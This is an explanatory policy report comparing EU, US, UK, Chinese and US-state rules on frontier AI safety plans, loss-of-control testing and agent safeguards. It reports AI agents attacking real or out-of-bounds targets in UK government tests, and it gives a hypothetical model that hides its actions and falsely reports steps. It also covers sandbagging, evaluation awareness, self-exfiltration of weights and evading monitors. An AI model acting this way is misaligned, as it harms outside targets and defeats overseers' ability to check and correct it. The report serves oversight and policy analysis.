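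The statute requires the plan to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, but it sets almost no minimum standards for the approach. On a literal reading, a company that wrote that it seldom uses outside assessors would satisfy the fifth item. The company must also comply with its plan, so breaking its own published rule breaks state law, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

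Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can put all this in the system card, a technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

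A model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", what the office learns depends on how often and how thoroughly the company assesses these risks.

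A company can change its plan at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer's test on 3 March shows that a model has crossed a threshold in its plan. On 5 March the developer raises the threshold, and on 10 March it releases the model. It has until 4 April to publish the change. A prosecutor could argue that the published version still bound the developer on the day of release, but the statute does not settle the point. The developer must also publish a transparency report by 10 March that summarises the risk assessment, so an attentive reader could notice the mismatch with the published plan before the justification appears.

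The EU Code also lets a company revise its plan, but the company must explain each revision in a dated changelog and show the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The company must also review the plan at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and the review must cover any instances in which the company failed to follow the plan.

### New York's dropped ban

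The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment removed this ban, and the text published by the New York State Senate repeals the old article without adding a comparable ban.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she made the general objection that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. The word "unreasonable" was open to dispute, so a developer could not have known before a release whether a court would later accept its judgement. But the ban was the only standard for releases in these state laws that a developer could not write for itself, and removing it left New York with California's model of publishing a plan and following it.

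New York's amended law requires plans to cover the same ten subjects as California's. It differs slightly in requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which makes a one-sentence answer harder to defend. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months must agree on a schedule with the new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

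New York keeps one condition for going ahead. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a company with a dangerous model could still meet the condition.

### Who decides how much risk is too much

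Under all these rules, the developer chooses the threshold at which its model becomes too dangerous. SB 53's casualty and damage figures define the kind of disaster the plan has to address, but they don't set how likely that disaster can be before a company has to stop. One company could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance and another a one-in-a-million chance, and both could comply.

The authorities differ in how easily they can object. In the EU, a signatory must justify its criteria and show why meeting them makes the risk acceptable. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission can reject a weak justification. It is less clear whether the Commission can examine many justifications closely. In a statement published with the Code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting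 said they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, but still wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

California can act if a developer fails to publish a plan, breaks it or makes misleading statements about it, but the statute has no test of whether the developer's chosen threshold is reasonable. New York's office may make rules to implement the state's law and may consider further reporting requirements, including having developers send it their plans. That power does not clearly extend to setting thresholds. On 15 May, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to change this, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would have the office set minimum standards for plans to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). The bill went to a Senate committee the same day.

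The best reason to leave the choice of threshold to developers is that nobody yet knows how to make it well. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking a capability to a level of risk. Legislators who wrote a number into law today would be guessing, but developers are guessing too, and they lose money when they set the threshold low. The EU's requirement of a written justification seems the better compromise, because it lets a regulator challenge a developer's reasoning without first setting a number.

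### An example: a model that does research and hides what it does

A hypothetical large developer has signed the EU Code, sells an older model in Europe and has just trained a new one with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses the new model only in its own laboratory for now but plans to sell it later. Its tests show that the new model can independently complete AI research tasks that would take a person four days. In some runs the model also deletes records of what it did or reports steps it never took.

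Both findings fall under loss of control in the Code, which lists deception and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the possible sources of that risk. The company has to write a scenario that combines the two findings, such as one in which the model hides a flaw in the research it does for its successor. The company must then estimate the risk and compare the model with its own risk tiers.

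Suppose the company's plan sets the next tier at seven days of unaided research and the model's measured result is only four. But a model that hides its actions may also hide its abilities, so the company needs a wide safety margin. If it believes its tests could show as little as half of the model's true ability, the real figure might be eight days, and it should treat the model as having reached the tier. The company chooses the factor of two itself and has to defend it to the AI Office. It must also doubt any safeguard that relies on the model's own account of its work.

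| Rule | What the company has to write down | Whether it has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, for a signatory | Scenarios, risk estimate, tiers and safety margin; a Model Report when it sells the model | Yes, until it judges the risk acceptable under its own criteria |
| AI Act, for a company that has not signed | Whatever it needs to show that it has tested the model and reduced the risk | The Act has no explicit stopping rule, but the duty to mitigate applies |
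| SB 53, California | Summary of its internal-use assessment for the state; a transparency report on release | Only if its own plan requires it |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | The same documents, with the summary going to New York's office | Only if its own plan requires it |

Both EU rows apply only if the Act covers the new model before it goes on sale, which the company could contest. Even if it did, it could not easily keep the model out of its paperwork, because the next Model Report on the product it already sells must outline how the company will develop that product over the following six months, including through other AI models. The AI Office would probably learn from that report that an internal model was doing much of the research, though perhaps not that the model concealed its actions.

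In California, the company could keep using the model if its plan allowed this, but it could not mislead the public about the risk. Announcing that none of its models had ever deceived it could be a false statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53. The deception might also be a reportable incident if the model did it during ordinary work to get around the company's monitoring, and if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

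No other government's rules clearly order a company to stop. The US federal and Chinese texts do not bind the company, and South Korea's statute requires it to manage risks.

### How to read a published plan

A plan can cover every required subject and still leave the company free to do as it likes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for detailed public assessment, partly because it shows each company which criteria it has missed and helps regulators find gaps. Readers can start such an assessment with the example plan from METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models. The example draws mainly on the EU Code and has sample wording with blanks for a company to fill in. METR warns that the example may not fully meet the Code, but it has separate sections on accepting risk and on the expected time until higher tiers, so readers can easily see when a real plan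 omits these subjects.

Vague tiers are the most common problem to look for. A phrase such as "significant autonomous capability" leaves the company to decide after each test whether the model has it. "Completes half of a fixed set of three-day research tasks without help" is much better, because two people with the same results would reach the same answer. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that thresholds in company plans were often implicit, so readers had to infer them from what a company did in response, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

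A company can also write its criteria after the test, and readers can usually tell this from the dates. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares company plans with the Code's measure on acceptable risk and lists the version of each plan, such as OpenAI's second version of 15 April 2025 and Google DeepMind's third of 22 September 2025. A reader can compare these dates with those of a model's release and its test report. If the company raised a threshold shortly before a release, it should have published a reason. Saving a copy of each version helps, since a company may replace the old one on its website.

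The third weakness is the lack of a named decision-maker. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also compares plans on this point, using the Code's measures on deciding whether to proceed and on assigning responsibility. "The company will review the risks before deployment" does not identify who can block deployment. A useful plan gives that person's job title or names the committee, and states whether the chief executive can overrule the decision. It should also apply the same procedure to extensive internal use. A plan triggered only by public release does not cover the months before it, when an agent may already be working on the company's own code.

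DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on open weights shows why such questions matter. Outsiders can partly check its comparisons with rival models, although the results may depend on the benchmark. The middle level requires "explicit approval", so a reader should check who gives it and whether that person also runs the release. At the top level, the reader should check how DeepSeek measures a "sufficient" margin of safety. The levels concern publishing weights, so they would not settle whether DeepSeek may keep using a risky model on its own servers.

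## Testing whether a model could escape control

A safety plan describes how a developer will judge its models, but the developer has to test a particular model to find out whether it would copy itself, switch off its monitoring or ignore an instruction to stop. The EU has by far the most detailed rules on these tests. California and New York make large developers describe and summarise their risk assessments but do not prescribe any tests, and South Korea's statute requires risk management in general terms. The US federal government and the United Kingdom invite developers to submit models for official testing, while China's guidance recommends a mix of company, third-party and official checks.

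### What the EU Code requires developers to examine

The AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice sets out how a signatory should do so. An appendix, in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, lists possible sources of systemic risk: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the conditions in which it runs. These entries bear most directly on loss of control:

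| Source of risk | Entries in the Code | What a tester wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Working autonomously, planning far ahead, evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, automating AI research, recognising an evaluation | Could the model escape control if it tried? |
| Tendencies | Departing from what people intend, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, colluding with other models, disregarding the law | Does it try when nobody has told it to? |
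| Operating conditions | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems; the degree of human oversight; weak security; safeguards that are easy to remove | Would its surroundings let it succeed? |

The Code requires tests of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" means a provider could rely mainly on tests of capability, even though these alone reveal little about control. The provider must consider the listed sources of risk when it identifies risks, but it doesn't have to run a separate test for each.

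The Code is stricter about the quality of tests. They must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, and another team with the same data and code should be able to reproduce the results. Providers can use sets of questions, practical tasks, simulations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They can also use "model organisms", which are models trained to have a particular fault, such as deceptiveness, so that researchers can study it. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of tasks will only reveal problems that someone thought of beforehand.

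A provider that relies on a safeguard to make a risk acceptable must also test the safeguard, including against attempts to remove it by retraining the model or to bypass it with cleverly worded prompts. In a recital, Samwald and colleagues add that the assessment should consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, since both can change how well a safeguard works.

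### Drawing out a model's full ability

Most models do better with more computing time, better software tools or a clearer prompt. Testers can provide these, or train the model further on the type of task in the test, to bring out its full ability. This is called elicitation. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk that testers underestimate the model or that it deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

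The number of attempts also matters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their elicitation, and the practices it records include giving a model five attempts at a task in weapons tests. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of five. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

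1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

The same model could therefore have a published score of 20 percent or 67 percent. The higher figure is usually more relevant to loss of control, because an agent that works all day can try again.

The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and they must match the setting in which the provider expects it to run. The first standard helps little with loss of control, which need not involve a malicious user. The second is more useful because a provider that plans to sell a model as an agent with access to a command line and a web browser must test it with equivalent tools, not only as a plain chatbot.

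Testers also need time and access. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most risks and methods. The team should be able to examine the model's internal activity and its chain of thought where appropriate, and to test a version with as few safeguards as possible. A model that refuses dangerous tasks may still be able to do them, and testers would miss that ability if they saw only refusals. The provider must also supply enough engineers to find software faults that make a model look weaker than it is.

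### External evaluators and when a developer can do without them

Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified external evaluators test the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares developers' practice with this requirement. The external evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of access as the internal team. Signatories may not store or analyse the external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, because a signatory could otherwise train the model to do well on those particular tests.

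A signatory can do without external evaluators in two cases. One is when it has looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

In the second, its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have passed through the Code's full assessment, and the provider must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

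- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

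This exemption avoids much unnecessary work on small updates, but it suits loss of control less well than weapons risks. Benchmarks measure ability, and training may have given a model a new tendency to resist correction even if its scores match its predecessor's. The third condition covers tendencies, but a provider that skips external testing is less likely to learn of such a change. The option to compare a model with one from before July 2025 matters less than it seems, because a model that scores no higher than one of those is now far behind the frontier.

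After release, a provider must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of its model on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exemption applies. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### The US order of June 2026, step by step

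President Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June, which the White House published, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a testing process with these steps:

1. **The developer volunteers.** It asks the government whether a model, possibly one still in development, is a covered frontier model. No rule obliges it to ask.
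2. **The government tests the model's hacking ability.** Agencies run classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the result passes the threshold. The agencies can share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate".
3. **The developer gives the government access.** This can last up to 30 days, with protections for the company's secrets, and comes before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners".
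4. **The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.** Early access is supposed to help them defend critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might benefit from such models.
5. **The developer releases the model when it chooses.** The order creates no power to stop it.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give partners access on 1 March 2027 and the public access a month later, the government's access could begin as early as 30 January. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU Code. But the American figure is a maximum, so one afternoon of access would also satisfy the order.

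A developer could complete every step without anyone checking whether its model resists being shut down, because the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities and the order has nothing like the Code's list of tendencies.

### The unpublished American framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August. On 3 August the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by the morning of their briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations the government was already carrying out.

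The review process was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". Outsiders know that the agencies reviewed Astra, but not which tests they ran or what they found.

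Keeping benchmark questions secret makes them harder to game and reveals nothing to attackers, but these reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that the government could publish the criteria and the definition of a covered model and classify only the sensitive details. It also warns that outsiders can't tell whether a company passed on merit or through political favour.

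Secrecy also affects competition. A company that did not attend the briefing must decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and the right has called for publication. Excluding open-source developers is unfortunate for preventing loss of control because they can't recall open-weight models, so testing before release is more useful to them than to other developers.

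The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will now shape the center's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

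Under the White House Accord, the six companies have also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Official testing in Britain and China

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no law to enforce and depends on developers' cooperation for access to models before release. In its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best ones in general ability. It argues that state evaluators can add national security expertise that private evaluators may lack. AISI also publishes some of its results, including embarrassing ones, so most of the public evidence from official tests of escape-related behaviour comes from Britain.

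China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* would combine companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster CCTV in a September report that China National Radio republished. Testers should adapt the content and setting of their tests as the technology changes, and test again in emergencies.

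The arrangement is attractive because companies know their models best and the possibility of a spot check gives them a reason to be honest. How well it works will depend on how often regulators check and what they look for. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, told CCTV that regular professional testing still had gaps, naming contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A weak guardrail could contribute to a loss of control, but testing in these areas would not directly show whether a model tries to avoid oversight.

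### What the British tests found

In late July 2026, AISI set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag" that proved they had succeeded. The prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. To measure Sol's underlying ability, it also switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally prevent people from misusing it for hacking.

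In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. They took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment.

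About 8 percent of runs went wrong, but this figure combines several models. Comparing Mythos 5 with Sol would also require knowing how many runs each model made. It is unclear how well the agents understood what they were doing. They had instructions to attack something, and some may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. That would make the behaviour less like defiance, but a successful attack would have harmed the targets just as much.

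Two months later, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, run entirely in simulation, that measured how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack nobody had asked for. Such an attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, so the damage can spread to their users. A pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-bounds targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for this test too.

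| | July 2026 test | Test of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Simulated networks with live internet access | Simulation only |
| Switched off | Cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers |
| What AISI counted | Unsanctioned actions against real targets | Completed attacks on simulated targets that were out of bounds |
| Result | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol |

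Neither test estimates how often an ordinary customer will see such behaviour. Most customers don't ask a model to break into networks, and those who do will normally run into the filters that AISI had removed. The results apply more closely to a developer's own staff and to security testers who work with reduced safeguards. They also matter if someone steals a model or finds a way around its filters.

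OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both results can be true because OpenAI simulated everyday programming, whereas AISI gave the model an aggressive task with few limits. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so they depend on the model's skill as well as its tendency to attack. For example, a model that tried in 60 percent of runs and succeeded in a tenth of its attempts would score 6 percent, while one that tried in 32 percent and succeeded in nine-tenths would score about 29 percent. Skill may not fully explain the higher completion rate, however, because AISI describes the attack activity itself as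 more frequent. Either way, the higher rate is bad news for a regulator concerned with loss of control, since a skilled model that rarely attacks can do more damage than a less skilled one that often tries and fails.

The July incident also showed that a test can create the danger it is meant to measure. AISI has since changed the security of its test environments and described the work that remains. On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents safely. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the test environment. Developers should assess the risks of a run beforehand and start it only when their leadership is satisfied with the protections.

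### Why a dangerous model can pass

Cutting the internet connection makes a test safer but less realistic, and an unrealistic test is easier for a model to recognise. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result will be too favourable. Suppose a model always behaves well in runs that it recognises as tests and breaks its limits in 5 percent of the others. If it recognises 80 percent of test runs, the testers will measure:

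0.2 × 5% = 1%

In real work that never resembles a test, the rate would be five times as high.

Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a practical problem for current models. OpenAI warns in its documentation for Astra that it limits what the alignment results can show. China's newest framework includes cases of models that deliberately did worse when they noticed an evaluation. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model attacks a simulated target only because it knows that nobody will get hurt. It could therefore have raised or lowered the 29.2 percent figure.

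The EU Code treats a model's ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of risk and requires testers to minimise deception. It doesn't specify how much recognition makes a result worthless, so the provider has to account for that uncertainty in its safety margin. The California and New York laws don't require developers to address the problem. The American benchmarks are secret, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

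Weak elicitation can hide both abilities and tendencies, especially if the behaviour is rare. The July runs give a sense of the numbers. If every run had the same 10-in-122 chance of an unsanctioned action, a tester who made only five runs would have had about a 65 percent chance of seeing none:

(112/122)^5 = 0.65

With 20 runs, the chance would still have been about 18 percent. Even 122 runs without an incident would not have ruled out a problem that occurs once in a hundred runs, and a popular agent may perform millions of tasks. The EU Code addresses this by setting requirements for computing budgets, repeated runs and time, but it sets no minimum number of runs. AISI's decisions to allow internet access and remove the classifiers were also forms of elicitation. A more cautious set-up would have protected outsiders better but might have missed the behaviour altogether.

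Testers can partly make up for these weaknesses by reading a model's chain of thought. The reasoning might show that the model considered disabling a monitor, which a correct final answer would not reveal. This works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects how the model actually reached its decision. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that independent tests of Astra found gaps in monitoring as well as breaches of scope. Those gaps could have causes other than unreadable reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence that the method is failing. They do suggest that testers should not depend on a single way of watching a model.

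The Code gives external evaluators access to the model's chain of thought where appropriate, and it suggests that developers remove training data that could teach a model to write misleading reasoning. But it lists transparent reasoning only as an example of an emerging safeguard, so a developer that has signed the Code can still build a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, as long as the developer can justify its judgement that the risk is acceptable. The state laws and the June order do not require readable reasoning either.

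## Limiting what a model can do and keeping it stoppable

Because tests can miss a dangerous tendency, a developer also needs protections that work when the model misbehaves. Governments name six: securing the model's weights (the files that hold its parameters) against theft and self-copying, isolating test environments, limiting an agent's permissions, monitoring what the agent does, having a person approve certain steps, and keeping the ability to interrupt the agent and undo its actions. The EU has the most detailed rules on weights and isolation. China covers the other four in more detail, though mainly in guidance.

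| Safeguard | Clearest official wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | AI Act: "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Statute |
| Securing weights | SB 53: against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | Statute, but the developer chooses the protection |
| Isolating the model | EU Code: sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Code that helps to show compliance |
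| Limiting permissions | China's Framework 3.0, Appendix 2: least privilege | Guidance |
| Monitoring actions | China's agent guidelines: "detect, intervene in, block, and recover from" improper behaviour | Guidance |
| Human approval | Framework 3.0, Appendix 2: a person approves high-risk operations | Guidance |
| Interrupting | AI Act, for high-risk uses: a "stop" button or similar procedure | Statute, but the duty does not apply yet |

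### Securing the weights

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or off switch. The result is much the same if the model copies itself to an outside server, so protecting the weights against theft also helps prevent escape.

The AI Act states the duty in a single clause, which the Code of Practice turns into a procedure. A signatory first defines a security goal that names the attackers its protections must withstand. The list must include insiders, non-state outside groups, and any other attackers the signatory expects. In setting the goal, the signatory must consider how capable its models are and will probably become. A leading developer would find it hard to justify leaving out foreign intelligence services.

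An appendix lists protections that meet such a goal. The company keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypts the files, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It reviews who has access at least every six months. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

The appendix lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, as an insider threat, and calls for sandboxes such as virtual machines to reduce that risk. It also suggests limiting how fast data can leave any system that has access to the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 10 megabytes a second but 33 days at one gigabyte an hour, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their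 size would shorten the 33 days to about eight.

These commitments end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

SB 53 and New York's amended law let large developers choose how to protect their unreleased model weights. As with the other subjects of its safety plan, a developer that described weak protection and applied it would comply.

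The word "parties" in SB 53 also leaves some doubt about whether the law covers a model that copies itself. An employee or a hacker is clearly a party, but a lawyer could argue that a model is not. The law's separate item on models that circumvent oversight during internal use would probably cover self-copying, as long as the possible harm is catastrophic.

### Containing and monitoring the model

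The Code's safety mitigations, which are separate from its security rules, must be appropriate to the risk and hold up under deliberate attack. The Code gives examples:

- filtering the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
- giving access first to vetted users and widening it gradually;
- giving agents identifiers and special communication protocols;
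- defending against a model that undermines its other safeguards.

A signatory can choose among these measures or use others. The list does not include human approval or an off switch, although a company could need either one to reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

US federal agencies have so far only collected ideas and given advice. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a request from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for information on measuring and improving the security of AI agents, with responses due 9 March. NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The ten practices three agencies published in October, which cover isolated test environments, are also voluntary.

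In Chinese documents, "sandbox" can mean either an environment that seals off a model or a regulatory trial, in which officials let a company try out a new product under supervision. A regulatory trial does not by itself seal off a model. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, used the technical sense on 1 September when she called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. TC260 uses the regulatory sense in the opening principles of its framework, where sandboxes allow room for new technology to go wrong and be corrected.

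### China's guidelines on agents

The Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planner) and the industry ministry issued the guidelines on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). An official said in the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. Xinhua also reported, in *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*, that a national database had recorded 111 vulnerabilities connected with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in two weeks of April.

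The best-known provision is less strict than news reports make it sound. In the bilingual version published by the newsletter Sinocism, it is part of a passage on improving the tools for building and running agents. The passage calls for China to develop products such as detectors of abnormal behaviour, and so strengthen four abilities: "detect, intervene in, block, and recover from". It doesn't name developers as responsible or set a level they must reach. Outlook India, drawing on Reuters, presents the provision as a duty on developers to become better at catching and correcting agents that misbehave.

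The sequence is still a useful description of control. A company has to notice the problem, step in, stop the action and repair the damage, and it can fail at any of these steps. For example, a bank gains little from detecting a wrong transfer within a second if it can't recall the money.

Under the guidelines, users should also know which decisions the agent makes autonomously and should keep the final decision. This protects a customer whose agent is about to book the wrong flight. It helps less when the user wants something harmful, or when a developer's own agents run overnight with nobody watching.

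City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in high-risk sectors will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. The guidelines support mandatory standards in fields "such as" healthcare, transport, media and public security, an open-ended list that does not mention payments.

Mondaq's legal analysis *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* calls the guidelines a policy document that shows where regulators are heading. Any firmer duties for companies would therefore be in the standards and notices that followed.

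### From Appendix 2 to a mandatory standard

Appendix 2 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* is a risk-management framework for agents, which OhmyNews compares to personnel management. An agent receives a unique identity when it starts and has access only to what its task requires. A person approves its high-risk operations. When the agent is taken out of service, the company withdraws its credentials and ends any processes it has left running. OhmyNews adds that South Korea has no comparable national system for agents.

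Identity and permissions come first because of three risks of agents that TC260 lists in the framework's main text: stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive authorisation. The text also lists misunderstood instructions, tampered tools and corrupted memory. Without a separate identity for each agent, a company investigating a wrong payment may be unable to tell whether an employee, an agent or an intruder made it.

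China already had standards for such identities when the framework appeared. The seven parts of GB/Z 185-2026 cover identity codes, identity management, how agents find and work with each other, and the tools they use. These are guiding standards, so companies don't have to follow them. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that they are also meant to cut costs and encourage companies to adopt agents. The market regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026).

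A separate mandatory standard would cover agent safety as a whole. The Standardization Administration of China commissioned it in a notice dated 27 June, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), under the English title "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". The Cyberspace Administration is in charge, and China Mobile, a state electronics-standards institute and the national computer emergency centre are drafting the text. They have 18 months, so the standard is due around the end of December 2027. The same notice commissions mandatory standards for woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs, so the government is using its ordinary procedure for product safety.

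No draft of the agent standard appears to be public yet. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) describes the standard as a way to turn broad red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test, which regulators could then use in supervision and in decisions about market entry. The standard concentrates on agents offered to the public, so it may not cover an agent that a company builds for its own accounts department or one that a frontier developer builds for its own research.

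TC260 is also preparing a less formal guide on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. The draft recommends identity checks and access control, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). The public could comment from 29 July to 12 August, and Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) lists the committee as processing the responses.

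The industry ministry's notice of 6 November has more immediate force because it is tied to a licence. Phones, tablets and wearables with a built-in agent must pass compatibility checks during testing for a network access licence, according to ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*. An agent may not access another company's app unless that app's developer has agreed by electronic signature. Before upgrading the agent on devices already in use, a manufacturer must send the ministry a plan. It must send a report afterwards, and can formally offer the service only after an expert assessment.

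That last step gives officials more say over an update than the EU Code gives the AI Office over a new model. But the checks cover compatibility, fraud, data and network security, and a model good at evading its overseers could pass them all.

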